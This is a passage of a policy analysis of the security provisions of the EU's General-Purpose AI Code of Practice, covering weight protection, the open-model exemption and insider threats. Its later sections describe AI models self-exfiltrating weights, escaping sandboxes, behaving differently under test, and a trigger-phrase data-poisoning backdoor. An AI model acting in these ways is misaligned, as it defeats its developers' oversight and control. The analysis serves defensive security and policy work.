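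To delete a model's parameters, a company would have to find and erase every copy, including backups and copies on evaluators' machines. Companies are also likely to keep old models for research or to compare them with new ones. Under this rule alone, the security commitment could last for many years.

### Staging the work as capabilities grow

The second draft applied every control to every copy from the start, with no exception for early training. The third draft let companies deal with their riskiest models and checkpoints first, but Measure II.7.6 granted this permission "without prejudice" to the rule that the security measures apply throughout the lifecycle. A company could therefore choose the order of the work, but it could hardly have left early checkpoints exposed for long.

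Measure 6.2 of the final Code goes further by letting companies stage the implementation of the required mitigations "appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities". Suppose a model writes barely coherent text one month into training, when it would be almost useless to a thief, but can find flaws in widely used software by the fourth month. The company could encrypt and register the weights from the beginning, and add the more expensive protections as the model approaches the level where theft would be dangerous.

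To do this safely, the company has to know how capable the model is during training. Measure 1.2 of the final Code requires light evaluations at trigger points that the company chooses, for example after a certain amount of computing. The third draft was more specific, suggesting a check at every two- to four-fold increase in effective computing. It also required companies to have mitigations in place before a model reached a risk tier that needed them. Measure 4.2 of the final Code loosens that rule, requiring a company to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

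So staging does not allow a company to wait until a model is dangerous to protect it. The glossary also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a schedule that leaves a dangerous checkpoint unprotected would not meet that definition. Lead times make this stricter in practice. If a protection takes a year to build and the model will need it in month four of training, the company has to start building it eight months before training begins.

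Under Measure 6.2, a company can take longer to reach its Security Goal for a model that is still weak, but it can't set the goal below a minimum level. That minimum comes from the glossary, since the wording of Measure 6.1 alone seems to leave room for planning against modest attackers only. The glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations by groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and already have major attack infrastructure. That is a serious criminal operation, close to the attacker that SL3 is meant to stop.

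The weakness of staging is that a thief who steals a checkpoint in month two, under light security, still has it after the company improves its defences. A criminal group could do little with it, but a thief with a lot of computing power could continue the training without paying for the first two months.

### An exemption that the third draft did not have

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so the company needs neither a Security Goal nor any of the Appendix 4 controls for the exempt model. Article 55 of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity, but the company can cite the exemption as evidence that the drafters considered protection unnecessary for such a model.

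This exemption is new in the final Code. Neither Commitment II.7 of the third draft nor any of its eight Measures includes it, so a company would have had to protect a weak systemic-risk model to SL3 even if a better one was free to download.

The earlier drafts let companies use comparisons between models only to reduce paperwork and testing. In the second draft, a company could write a less detailed Model Report if its model was well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already on sale. In the third, it could reuse the risk analysis of a model from which the new one was derived, and skip outside assessment before launch if the new model was as safe as an existing one. In a note on the rule for derived models, the drafters warned that too broad a definition of "similar models" could open "a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback.

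The chairs gave no reason for extending the idea to security, but the growing number of models is a likely one. The second draft assumed that few models would pose systemic risk, and warned that otherwise the Code might need a tiered system that concentrated on the most dangerous. In March 2025 the chairs still thought the assumption was correct, but by July the estimates they cited suggested that there would be more than a few such models. Exempting models that trail the open ones is a crude way to create tiers, but it removes many models at once.

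### When a leading model might leave the commitment

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose a company starts training a model on 1 March 2026 and launches it on 1 September as the most capable model in the world, keeping the weights to itself. If the lag holds, an open model of about the same capability appears around 1 January 2027. The exemption requires the closed model to be inferior, so it would not apply until a slightly better open model appeared, perhaps in February.

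On that timetable, Commitment 6 would have protected the weights for about eleven months, six before launch and five after, and the company might still be selling the model when the protection ended. Without the exemption, the protection would have lasted until the company deleted or published the weights. The exemption is therefore likely to determine when the commitment ends for most models, and the wording about deletion will matter mainly for models that no open model has overtaken.

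The company can't assume the exemption will start in February, however. It depends on the release of an open model that beats this particular closed model, and the average lag is a poor guide to when that will happen because some closed models are further ahead than others. The lag also depends on a small number of developers continuing to publish their best work. If they stopped, the gap would grow every month, and no closed model at the frontier would become exempt.

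An average lag also hides differences between skills. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Test (hypothetical scores out of 100) | Closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78 | 88 |
| Programming | 74 | 86 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 70 | 57 |
| Average | 74 | 77 |

Judged by average performance, the closed model is inferior to a model that anyone can download, so the company could stop protecting it. But a criminal group that wants to break into computer systems would still gain from stealing it, because no downloadable model is as good at that task. Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether to compare models by their average performance or by their performance on individual tasks.

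The final Code contains a test that would handle this case, but it doesn't use the test for security. Under Appendix 2.2, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if its scores on the relevant benchmarks are all lower or equal, within a negligible margin of error. The model must also have no materially different way to cause harm and no known difference that could materially increase the risk. The company must allow a safety margin for missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or apply the rules in full.

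Commitment 6 does not refer to Appendix 2.2. Some of the appendix would fit poorly, because it generally requires the reference model to be safe, whereas only the open model's availability matters to a thief. But the rule that all relevant scores must be lower would be easy to apply here. The glossary's only guidance on the exemption is that the comparison concerns a single version of each model.

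A public version of a model that refuses many questions about biology may score badly on a biology test, while the helpful-only version scores well. If the company compares each version separately, the public version could be exempt while the helpful-only version remains protected. A company that tested only the public version and then relaxed its security for both would be misreading the exemption.

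### Whether the exemption makes sense

The argument for exempting a model that is less capable than a freely downloadable one is strong as far as theft is concerned. A criminal who can download the better model for free gains very little by stealing the worse one, so the company's security spending prevents almost no harm. The exemption is also consistent with the Act, which ties systemic risk to the most capable models.

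Fairness between companies is another reason for the exemption. Publishing a model ends the security commitment for it, so without the exemption, a company that kept a weaker model private would have to defend it against professional criminals, while a competitor that had published a stronger one would not. The exemption also lets smaller developers spend their money on testing, or on protecting a later model that does lead the field.

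These arguments hold only if "inferior" means inferior at everything that matters for systemic risk. The company makes that judgement itself, and it has a financial interest in the result. The judgement also gets less scrutiny than a similar claim about testing, because Measure 7.3 requires a company to justify any use of the "similarly safe or safer" rule in its Model Report but doesn't require the same for the security exemption. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its key decisions on risk and give the AI Office that information on request, so the AI Office might learn how the company made the comparison only by asking.

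Comparing models by capability also ignores the cost of running them. An open model might need a rack of expensive servers, while a slightly weaker closed model runs on one good computer. A small group could then run thousands of copies of the weaker model for the price of running a few of the open one, so stealing the closed model would add a lot to what the group could do.

The more serious problem with the exemption is that Commitment 6 covers sabotage as well as theft. Appendix 4 requires companies to guard against, for example, an insider who tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves later. Having a better model available for download doesn't reduce that danger. If millions of people use the exempt model, an attacker who can alter it unnoticed could cause widespread harm, even if its test scores are mediocre. The small value of a stolen copy is the basis for the exemption,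 but it doesn't justify dropping the protections against sabotage.

Interpretation could solve much of this. Signatories must read the Code in light of its aim, so the better reading is that a model is inferior only if it is weaker in every capability relevant to the four risks all companies must assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could object that the drafters wrote a detailed test in Appendix 2.2 and chose not to apply it here. The sabotage problem is harder to solve this way, because the text exempts the model from the whole Commitment.

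The wording would also produce a strange result after a theft. Commitment 6 does not require that the developer itself published the downloadable model. If thieves posted the weights of the world's most capable model online, the parameters would be publicly available and the victim would no longer have to protect them, which is reasonable. But every less capable model from every other Signatory could also become exempt, even though those models would be just as dangerous as before. The drafters may have accepted this because the most dangerous model to lose would already be public, or they may not have thought of it.

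## Controls on stored weights and on access to them

If a model falls under the security commitment, the company needs to know where its weights are and control who and what can read them. In the European Commission's second draft, Measure 12.3 covered stored weights, Measure 12.4 covered the people and software with access to them, and Measure 12.1 covered ordinary office security. The third draft kept these groups in Measures II.7.3, II.7.4 and II.7.1, and the final Code has them in Appendices 4.2, 4.3 and 4.1.

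Most of the controls stayed almost the same across all three texts. The drafters changed a few important words, dropped one control, tightened another, and rewrote the conditions under which a company may use an alternative control.

### Keeping track of the copies

The second draft required a registry of all devices and locations where the company stores model weights. The third draft made this a "secure internal registry", presumably because a list of every place that holds the weights would be useful to a thief, and the final Code keeps that wording. If an evaluation team copies a checkpoint to a test server and forgets about it, a complete registry lets the security team find and delete the copy.

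Unrecorded copies would make the registry inaccurate, so all three texts also require controls on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage, such as a private laptop or a personal cloud account. The second and third drafts also listed monitoring of access, but the final Code mentions only access management and copy alerts. Monitoring would have revealed an employee who repeatedly opened the weight files without copying them to an outside device, but a copy alert would not. Omitting access monitoring probably matters little, because the final Code's rules on testing and response separately require tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices.

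Storage on dedicated devices is the control that disappeared after the third draft. The second and third drafts limited machines holding weights to data, code and services that the company treated as equally sensitive, because attackers often get in through the weakest program on a machine. If a server holding the weights also runs an old internal booking tool, someone who breaks into that tool is already on the same machine as the weights.

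The drafters did not explain why they removed it. It may have been too awkward for companies that rent storage from a cloud provider, whose customers may share equipment. The final Code requires "zero trust architecture", a network design in which no connection is trusted merely because it comes from inside the company. This makes it harder for an intruder to move between machines, but it helps less when the weak program and the weights are on the same machine.

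### Encryption and the keys

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key can read them. All three texts set the minimum at 256-bit security, so an attacker without the key would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) possibilities. At a billion billion keys per second, that would take more than 10⁵¹ years, so an attacker would do better to try to steal the key.

For this reason the texts also specify that the company keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer. A company can set the chip to release a key only if the machine has started up with the expected software. A thief who pulls out the disk gets unreadable data, because the key is still in the chip on the original machine.

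The second draft required the weights to be "always encrypted in storage and transport". The third draft allowed companies to replace the TPM with something better if the industry adopted higher standards after the Code's publication. The final Code omits that option because it now has a general rule on alternatives. It also qualifies the encryption requirement, so companies must ensure that the weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". "Always" and "as appropriate" conflict, and which one prevails depends on the glossary.

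### Weights in use

A computer must decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. All three texts let companies decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only to non-persistent memory, which is erased when the computer switches off. Decrypted weights written to a disk could remain in a temporary file or a backup long after the job had finished.

The weights are still exposed in working memory, which an administrator or intruder who controls the operating system can normally read. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read. The hardware can also prove to an outside party which software is running inside ("attestation"), so the company can withhold the decryption key until it has verified the proof.

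This control is the most demanding on the list because a large model runs on many chips, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The drafters qualified the requirement from the start. Companies had to use the control "once available and practical" in the second draft and "if feasible" in the third draft's examples, while the final Code requires it "as appropriate".

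All three texts also restrict physical entry to data centres and other sensitive working environments to the people who need to be there. They require regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices, such as a recorder plugged into a rack. The first two texts also had a separate item on physical intrusion in their general lists. The final Code has only the rule for sensitive sites, so an ordinary sales office no longer has to meet any physical security requirement.

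### Who and what can reach the weights

People and programs access the weights through interfaces, such as the software that feeds a customer's question to the model or a tool that lets researchers inspect what happens inside it. Under all three texts, a company has to explicitly authorise only the software and people that need access. It enforces this with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a hardware key.

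Permissions tend to pile up as people change jobs, so the company also has to review them. The second draft required reviews "on a regular basis" but set no maximum interval. The third draft specified at least every six months, though only as one of its examples. The final Code lists the six-month limit as a requirement, the clearest case of a control becoming stricter. If a company reviews its permissions on 1 January and a researcher moves to an unrelated team the next day, the researcher should lose access at once. If nobody removes it, the next review, due by about 1 July, is meant to catch the error.

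Two smaller changes in the same item loosen the requirement instead. Companies now have to "check" the permissions rather than "audit" them, a word in the earlier drafts that suggests a more formal exercise. The drafters also deleted the phrase "both direct or indirect access". An administrator who can't open the weight files but can reset the password of someone who can has indirect access. A careful company will still include such people in its checks.

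The second and third drafts required a security team to thoroughly review any software interface with access to the weights. In the final Code, the company can choose that review, automated security reviews of the interface's code, or both. A good argument for the automated option is that developers may change an interface several times a day, and a team of people can't read every change thoroughly.

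The automated review only has to match the highest level of automated review that the company uses "for other sensitive code", so a company that barely scans its other sensitive code has a low standard to meet.

### Output limits

Companies must also harden the interfaces by removing functions and routes that a thief could use to extract the weights. Each of the three texts gives output rate limiting as an example. Rate limiting works because weights are large compared with a model's normal output.

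A group of servers that answers 500 users at once, sending each about 200 bytes of text per second, has to send out about 100 kilobytes per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at twice that rate, a thief who had taken over the servers would need nearly 58 days to send out one terabyte (a trillion bytes) of weights through the same channel. Over an uncapped connection of ten gigabits per second, the same theft would take less than 15 minutes.

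The cap has to cover all the exits together. If the company runs a hundred such groups, each with its own cap, a thief who controls all of them can send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 14 hours. The Code lets the company choose the rate and scope of the limit. Rate limiting is only an example, so a company could also harden its interfaces in another way and still follow the list.

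Some people, such as engineers repairing a damaged checkpoint, need less restricted access to the weights. The second draft required companies to limit the number of people with this "non-hardened" access. The third draft omitted this requirement, and the final Code restored it without setting a maximum number.

The second draft also set a numerical target for the access controls, KPI 12.4.1, under which 100 percent of "defined interfaces and access points" would have the specified controls. In a note on monitoring models after release in the European Commission's third draft, the drafters explained that they had removed the KPIs there because they were inflexible and "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means hitting the number while missing its purpose. The same objection applies to KPI 12.4.1, since the percentage counted only the interfaces that the company had defined, and an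 old debugging tool that nobody had listed would not have lowered the score.

### The rest of the company's network

An attacker trying to reach the weights usually starts with a stolen password or an infected attachment. The second draft's short list of general security measures included strong password policies, email filtering, protected wireless networks, rules on untrusted removable media such as USB sticks, and regular software updates. The third draft reworded some of these more broadly, for example by replacing password policies with "strong identity and access management practices".

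The final Code keeps the broad phrase and specifies the minimum it requires. Besides strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, a company must restrict the sharing of devices and accounts, separate guest networks from the work network, and protect wireless networks to the same standard as wired ones. It must also use 802.1X, a standard that requires a device to identify itself before connecting to the network. The final text is much more detailed on these controls than either draft.

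The third draft would have committed companies to "strong protections against social engineering", which covers any trick that gets people to hand over access. The final Code lists only email filtering, which does not stop criminals who phone and pretend to be from the IT department.

| Control | Second draft (required) | Third draft (examples) | Final Code (required, or an equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
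| Registry of copies | Yes | Yes, "secure internal" | Yes, "secure internal" |
| Alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Yes, with monitoring of access | Yes, with monitoring of access | Yes, without monitoring of access |
| Storage on dedicated devices | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Encryption, 256-bit, keys on a TPM | Always | Always; later, higher standards may replace the TPM | Always, "as appropriate" |
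| Decryption only to non-persistent memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential computing | "Once available and practical" | "If feasible" | "As appropriate" |
| Physical access limits and inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review of access permissions | "On a regular basis" | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Review of interfaces | Security team | Security team | Security team and/or automated review |
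| Output rate limits | Example of a method | Example of a method | Example of a method |
| Limit on people with non-hardened access | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

### What "as appropriate" means

The glossary in the European Commission's text of the final Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary against systemic risk, through "best practices, the state of the art", or more innovative methods that go further. A company that must do something "as appropriate" therefore can't just do it when it sees fit, as the everyday meaning would allow. The third draft's glossary did not define the word.

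The definition of "appropriate" depends on two others. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" means the forefront beyond best practice. To call its security appropriate, a company must therefore at least match what its peers consider best. Where the first recital expects the state of the art, a company can use something less advanced only if that "conclusively" rules out systemic risk.

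This leaves companies little room to avoid encrypting stored weights. Encryption is clearly suitable, and it is hard to think of a copy of a dangerous model for which it would be unnecessary. A company might argue that it can leave some checkpoints unencrypted on isolated disks for a few minutes during training if encrypting them would slow the whole run. It might also argue that a very early checkpoint doesn't need encryption because it is of little use to anyone.

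Where encryption does apply, the company must use at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a TPM, because the clause lists both after "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. So the added words make a difference in unusual cases but hardly weaken the rule as a whole.

The change matters more for confidential computing. "Once available and practical" was a condition about technology and cost, so every company would have had to use the technique once it became practical, however modest the risk from its model. "As appropriate" depends instead on whether the protection is necessary against systemic risk.

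Under the second draft, a company whose chips supported confidential computing would have had to turn it on, even if its model barely counted as posing systemic risk. Under the final Code, that company can argue that other controls are enough. A company with a very dangerous model and older chips that lack the feature would have been excused under the second draft until it could practically get new hardware. The final Code's definition of "appropriate" does not include cost or convenience, so this company needs either confidential computing or an equally effective alternative.

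On paper, the new wording matches the burden to the risk, but its reference to what other providers accept could keep the standard low for all of them. If none uses confidential computing, each can say that it is not yet best practice. The AI Office could reply that the technique is state of the art and therefore often required, but pointing to a company that already uses it would be easier.

### Mitigation objectives and the right to deviate

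Each item in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 sets a mitigation objective, which the company has to achieve, followed by a point (a), the control that the drafters expect to achieve it. Under Measure 6.2, a company may deviate from any point (a), "e.g. due to the Signatory's organisational context and digital infrastructure", if it implements an alternative that achieves the same objective.

The second draft had no such right to deviate. The third draft's lists were only examples, but under the final Code the AI Office can check each control and ask what replaced any that are missing.

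Suppose a company trains its model on several thousand rented servers. Under the list, it would keep the encryption keys on a TPM in each machine. Because the servers change from week to week, the company prefers a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that many machines can use over a network. The master key never leaves the module. To get access to the weights, a server must prove its identity and the state of its software to the module, which then issues a temporary key that expires after a few hours.

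The company has deviated from the listed control, so it must show that its system achieves the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights during transport and storage. A stolen disk is still useless because the temporary key was only in the server's working memory. Anyone who intercepts a transfer also gets only encrypted data. But the module creates a risk that the separate chips did not, since one of its administrators might be able to unlock every copy of the weights.

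The company could address this by requiring two administrators to approve any change to the list of servers that can obtain keys. With that safeguard, the alternative plausibly works as well as the listed control, and in one respect better, because the company can cut off a suspicious server by refusing it a new key. The alternative would fail if the company saved the keys on the same disk as the weights, because a thief who took the disk would have both.

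How strong an alternative control must be depends on the wording of the objective. Five of the six objectives for stored weights begin with "prevention", a demanding standard because no control prevents every theft. The objectives for software updates, email filtering and hardened interfaces require only "reduction of the risk", so a company could try to replace a strong control with a weak one that reduces the risk slightly. Measure 6.2 blocks this by separately requiring that the mitigations together meet the Security Goal, but the company sets that goal, and a weaker goal gives less protection.

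The company does not need permission to deviate, but it has to justify each alternative in its Model Report under Measure 7.3. The report is due when the model goes on the market, and by then the company may have trained the model for months with the alternative in place. Under Measure 7.7 the AI Office can accept an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report does not have to include these justifications. Thieves could therefore exploit a flaw in the example's key system throughout training and for the first three weeks of sales before the AI Office read about it.

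The qualifier "as appropriate" leads to even less documentation. The list requires confidential computing only where appropriate, so a company that decides the technique is unnecessary for its model can say that it has followed the list and owes no justification for an alternative. The Model Report must describe the controls that the company implemented, so a reader can learn that one is missing only by noticing that the report doesn't mention it.

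The objective still applies to a company that leaves out confidential computing. The company must prevent unauthorised access to weights in use by other means and explain in the Model Report how its controls meet the Security Goal. It would be useful for the AI Office to ask about confidential computing directly.

### The missing technical standards

In the second draft, each group of controls had to be "in line with" published technical standards. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service company's controls, appeared in the general group. NIST 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute, appeared in all three groups. For interfaces, the draft also listed NIST SP 800-171, written for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and INCITS 359-2004, an American standard on granting access according to a person's role.

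The third draft kept the same standards but strengthened the wording, so that the measures "shall accord with" up-to-date versions. Oddly, this made accordance with NIST 800-53 an obligation, while encrypting weights was only an example. A company could have chosen its own controls, but it would have had to check them against a catalogue written for American federal agencies.

The final Code's appendices name none of these standards, and the reporting duty in Measure 7.3 does not oblige a company to align with any of them. The only standard in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 that a security manager might know is 802.1X. The third draft also cited the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, which are EU cybersecurity laws. The final Code dropped these citations, but the laws bind the companies they cover regardless.

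Standards cover matters that the Code's own lists leave out, such as vetting hardware and software suppliers, and a company in line with NIST 800-53 would have had to consider them. But the references to standards were vague. NIST 800-53 contains hundreds of controls, with different selections for low, moderate and high levels of risk, and for stored weights the drafters cited the whole catalogue without choosing a level. Two companies with very different security could both have claimed to be in line with it.

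Fixed references to standards also go out of date. The third draft's "up-to-date" standards included INCITS 359-2004, which its publisher had already revised in 2012. On balance, the mitigation objectives are a better test than the standards were, because they concern the weights themselves. The recitals still allow companies to rely on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions" of the safety chapter. For example, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could help show that a company patches its systems carefully, but not that nobody can read the weights while the model is running.

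## Insider threats, from staff and from AI models

Storage and access controls protect model weights from unauthorized people, but much less well from an engineer who has to open the weights every day or an AI model with an account on the company's systems. The first draft only briefly suggested that companies screen for insider threats, and each later version added to this.

### What each text added

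Measure 12.5 of the European Commission's second draft required background checks and staff training on recognising and reporting insider threats. The draft treated the loss of human oversight over models as a systemic risk, but none of its security Measures addressed the possibility of theft or sabotage by a model.

In the European Commission's third draft, the headline commitment counted "humans or AI systems" among possible insiders. Measure II.7.5 mentioned sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control. The drafters also added sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, to their examples. None of that draft's eight security Measures mentions checks on training data or integrity testing of staff, so both date from the final Code.

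| Control | Second draft (required) | Third draft (examples) | Final Code (required, or an equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a smaller group |
| Training on insider threats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxes around models | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Checks of training data for tampering | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Periodic personnel integrity testing | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

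*Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary by the security professionals' association ASIS International, counts four insider-threat requirements in the final Code, the four in Appendix 4.4. Integrity testing is in Appendix 4.5, with the rules on assurance.

The second and third drafts referred to two controls in the American catalogue NIST 800-53. One requires organisations to screen people before granting access and again under conditions the organisation sets. The other requires an insider threat programme with a response team drawn from several departments. Appendix 4.4 of the final Code requires neither repeat screening nor such a programme.

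### Who gets a background check

In the second and third drafts, the background checks covered employees and contractors who had, or might reasonably obtain, access to any of the following:

- unreleased weights,
- associated assets, such as algorithmic insights, or
- systems that control the storage or use of the weights.

The European Commission's final Code limits the checks to people who have or might reasonably obtain "read or write access" to the parameters or to the systems that manage access to them.

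| Person | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who moves checkpoints between servers | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator who decides which accounts can open the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Operator who starts and stops the model but can't read its weights | Yes | Probably not |
| Researcher who knows the training methods but can't open the weights | Yes | No |
| Engineer who prepares the training data | Yes | No |

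The smaller group has practical advantages. If 600 people at a company work with the training code and 60 of them can also reach the weights, the third draft's example would have meant 600 checks. The final Code would require 60, so the company could do each one more thoroughly. Background checks also intrude on people's privacy, and EU data protection law restricts what employers may do with criminal records.

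The case against the change is strongest for the last person in the table. The final Code requires companies to check training data for tampering, but it no longer requires background checks for the people best placed to tamper with it, because write access to the data doesn't count as write access to the parameters, even though the data shapes the parameters.

The Code does not specify what a check should cover or which findings should rule someone out. The stated aim of the checks is to protect the parameters from insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", so they mostly concern who is given access. A check at hiring might find a forged CV or a fraud conviction, but it cannot show whether an employee will become resentful three years later, and a competent spy will have arranged a clean record. The glossary's examples of insiders also include senior management, to whom the people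 running the checks ultimately report.

The same background-check rule applies to outside evaluators who could access the weights. Appendix 3.5 requires companies to give evaluators adequate access to the model, but "without prejudice" to these checks. Most evaluators would not need a check, because they can test a model through an interface without being able to read its weights.

### Why a model can count as an insider

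Insiders are dangerous because the company has already given them access to its systems. AI companies increasingly give their models this kind of access too, so they can write code, run experiments and repair failed training jobs. Measure 7.1 of the final Code reflects this practice by requiring the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models.

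The drafters explained in the third draft that they had added models as insiders "to account for rogue internal deployment threat models". Internal deployment means a company uses a model for its own work, often before selling it. For example, a company might give its newest model an account on the training cluster to restart failed jobs, which requires reading logs and opening checkpoints. The model could then copy a checkpoint to a rented server outside the company. This could happen without an outsider breaking in or an employee breaking a rule, and in the access logs it would look like an authorised account opening a file it often opens.

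The final Code's definition of insider threats lists model self-exfiltration as an example, so a company can't escape the rule by arguing that its model, unlike a disloyal employee, had no grudge, took no bribe and meant no harm. The definition also includes accidental leakage, which involves no hostility, although its reference to "hostile operations" seems to require some intent.

Why a model copies its weights matters little for security, because in every case the company needs to stop the copy from leaving. The model might do it because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any available means, because a dishonest employee told it to, or because it followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

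The analogy between staff and models is weaker for remedies. Nobody can run a background check on a model or prosecute it, but a company can log everything it does, which would be intolerable for an employee, and test it thousands of times before giving it access. These tests are the nearest thing to a background check, and they share its main weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Appendix 3.2 requires companies to use evaluation techniques that minimise this risk, but doesn't require them to eliminate it.

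The definition of self-exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Read literally, it includes a model that opens its own weight file without permission, even if it doesn't send the file anywhere. This matters because exfiltration triggers a duty to report to the AI Office.

The final Code requires companies to consider insider threats from any AI model, but the sandboxes in Appendix 4.4 are required only around systemic-risk models. The Code uses "model" to mean a systemic-risk model and "AI model" to mean any kind. A company therefore has to consider its small coding assistant when it plans its security, but the list doesn't require a sandbox around it. A weak assistant with too many permissions could still copy the weights of a much stronger model, and the company would have to rely on its access controls to prevent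 this.

Because the broad definition of insider threats includes models and accidents, training staff to recognise and report them has to cover more than suspicious colleagues. An engineer should know, for example, to report an AI agent that keeps asking for passwords it doesn't need. The training should also make clear that whistleblowers are not insider threats. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the provider doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

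### What a sandbox can assure

The third draft mentioned only "sandboxes around GPAISRs" (systemic-risk models). The final Code gives virtual machines and code execution isolation as examples of sandboxes. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own files and limited network connection.

The weights normally stay outside the sandbox. The model runs on the company's AI servers and produces text, some of which is code or commands that are run in the sandbox. If the model writes a program that deletes every file it can find, the program deletes the files in the virtual machine, and the company replaces the machine with a fresh one. If the program searches for weights, it finds none, provided that the virtual machine has no connection to where the company keeps them.

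A well-configured sandbox therefore gives good protection against accidents and clumsy attempts. It also forces everything the model does through a few openings that the company can monitor. But it has several limits.

- **Openings.** A model that writes software needs to download other software, read the company's code and run tests. Each connection that makes it useful is also a possible way out.
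- **Flaws in the sandbox.** Sandboxes are software, and software has bugs. A model that is good at finding bugs, which is one of the abilities that make it dangerous to lose, is also better at escaping.
- **Output that people carry out.** If an engineer approves a program that the model wrote and installs it on the company's servers, the program now runs outside the sandbox with whatever permissions the engineer gave it.
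- **Silence.** A model that has never tried to leave may be harmless, or it may not have had a good opportunity.

Even a small chance of failure matters at scale. If a company runs a million AI agent tasks a year, and the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping its sandbox during each one, the company should expect about ten escapes a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a year with no escapes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If each of 1,000 employees had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the company would expect one theft per century. Real escapes would probably be more clustered than this calculation assumes, because copies of one model tend to behave alike, and a method that works for one may work for hundreds.

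According to OpenAI, its agents left a test environment and reached outside systems in July 2026. This shows that isolation can fail and that a company needs other defences behind it. The final Code provides some. An agent that escapes its sandbox should still lack the permissions and keys needed to open the weights, and the limits on outgoing traffic apply to models as well as to human thieves.

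The mitigation objective for self-exfiltration is realistic: it is "reduction of the risk", whereas the objectives for stored weights are mostly to prevent harm. Because the security commitment applies along the entire model lifecycle, a company can't isolate a model for safety tests and then remove the sandbox when its own engineers start using the model. But the Code doesn't specify how strict the sandbox must be, so a company could choose a much looser one for internal use. That would defeat the purpose the drafters gave in the third draft, which was to address the danger from everyday internal use.

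### Tampering with the training data

An insider can do harm with a model without stealing it. For example, an employee could add a few hundred documents to the training data in which an odd phrase is always followed by computer code with a hidden security flaw. The model might pass all its tests, because no tester types the phrase. The employee, or anyone else who learned the phrase, could then make the model write flawed code for a company that trusts it.

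Appendix 4.4 requires companies to check training data "for indications of tampering" but doesn't specify how. One method that takes little compute is to make a digital fingerprint of every file when the company approves it, and again just before training. If someone has changed even one letter, the fingerprints won't match. This catches changes made after approval, but not documents that were already poisoned when the company collected them. To find those, the company has to search for suspicious patterns, which is much harder in a data set of trillions of words.

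Companies may already be doing some of this work, since Measure 3.1 lists reviewing training data for poisoning or tampering as one way to gather information about systemic risk. The same review could also help guard against insider threats.

The control checks only the training data, but its objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage "to model training and use". An insider could instead alter the training code or the automatic scoring of the model's answers during training. After training, an insider could replace the approved weights on the company's servers with an altered copy. A check of the training data would detect none of this. The same fingerprinting method would work for code and weights, and a careful company would use it for both, but the Code doesn't list this use.

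Sabotage by a model is harder to detect in this way. Companies use existing models to write and grade training examples for new ones. If a model adds something harmful to the examples it writes, there is no earlier, clean version to compare them with. The AI Office can at least learn which uses of models to ask about, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe, at a high level, how the company plans to use other AI models in developing this one over the following six months.

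### Testing the staff

The last addition is "periodic personnel integrity testing" in Appendix 4.5. The glossary doesn't define the term, which has two different meanings. In recruitment, an integrity test is usually a questionnaire that is supposed to measure honesty, while in policing it is a staged situation, such as handing an officer a lost wallet full of cash to see whether they turn it in.

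The test in the Code is meant to validate the company's protections against insiders, which suggests the police meaning, a staged test. A questionnaire might reveal something about an employee, but it can't show whether the protections work. In a staged test, someone working for the company's security team might pose as a recruiter for a rival and offer an engineer money for a checkpoint. If the engineer reports the offer, the training has worked. If the engineer starts copying the file, the company finds out whether the copy alert goes off.

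Staff who discover that the company has been trying to trick them with such tests may trust it less and report fewer real problems. Secret tests also raise questions under national labour law and EU data protection law. A company with these concerns could tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, but not when, or use an alternative that achieves the same objective. The Code sets no interval for the tests, although it does for checks of access permissions.

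Integrity testing covers only people, although the protections it is meant to validate include sandboxes for models. The equivalent test for a model would be to put it in its sandbox, instruct it to escape, and record how far it gets. A company might run this test during its ordinary security testing or loss-of-control evaluations, but Appendix 4.5 doesn't list it as a way to validate the protections against insiders.

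## Testing, outside review and reporting of security

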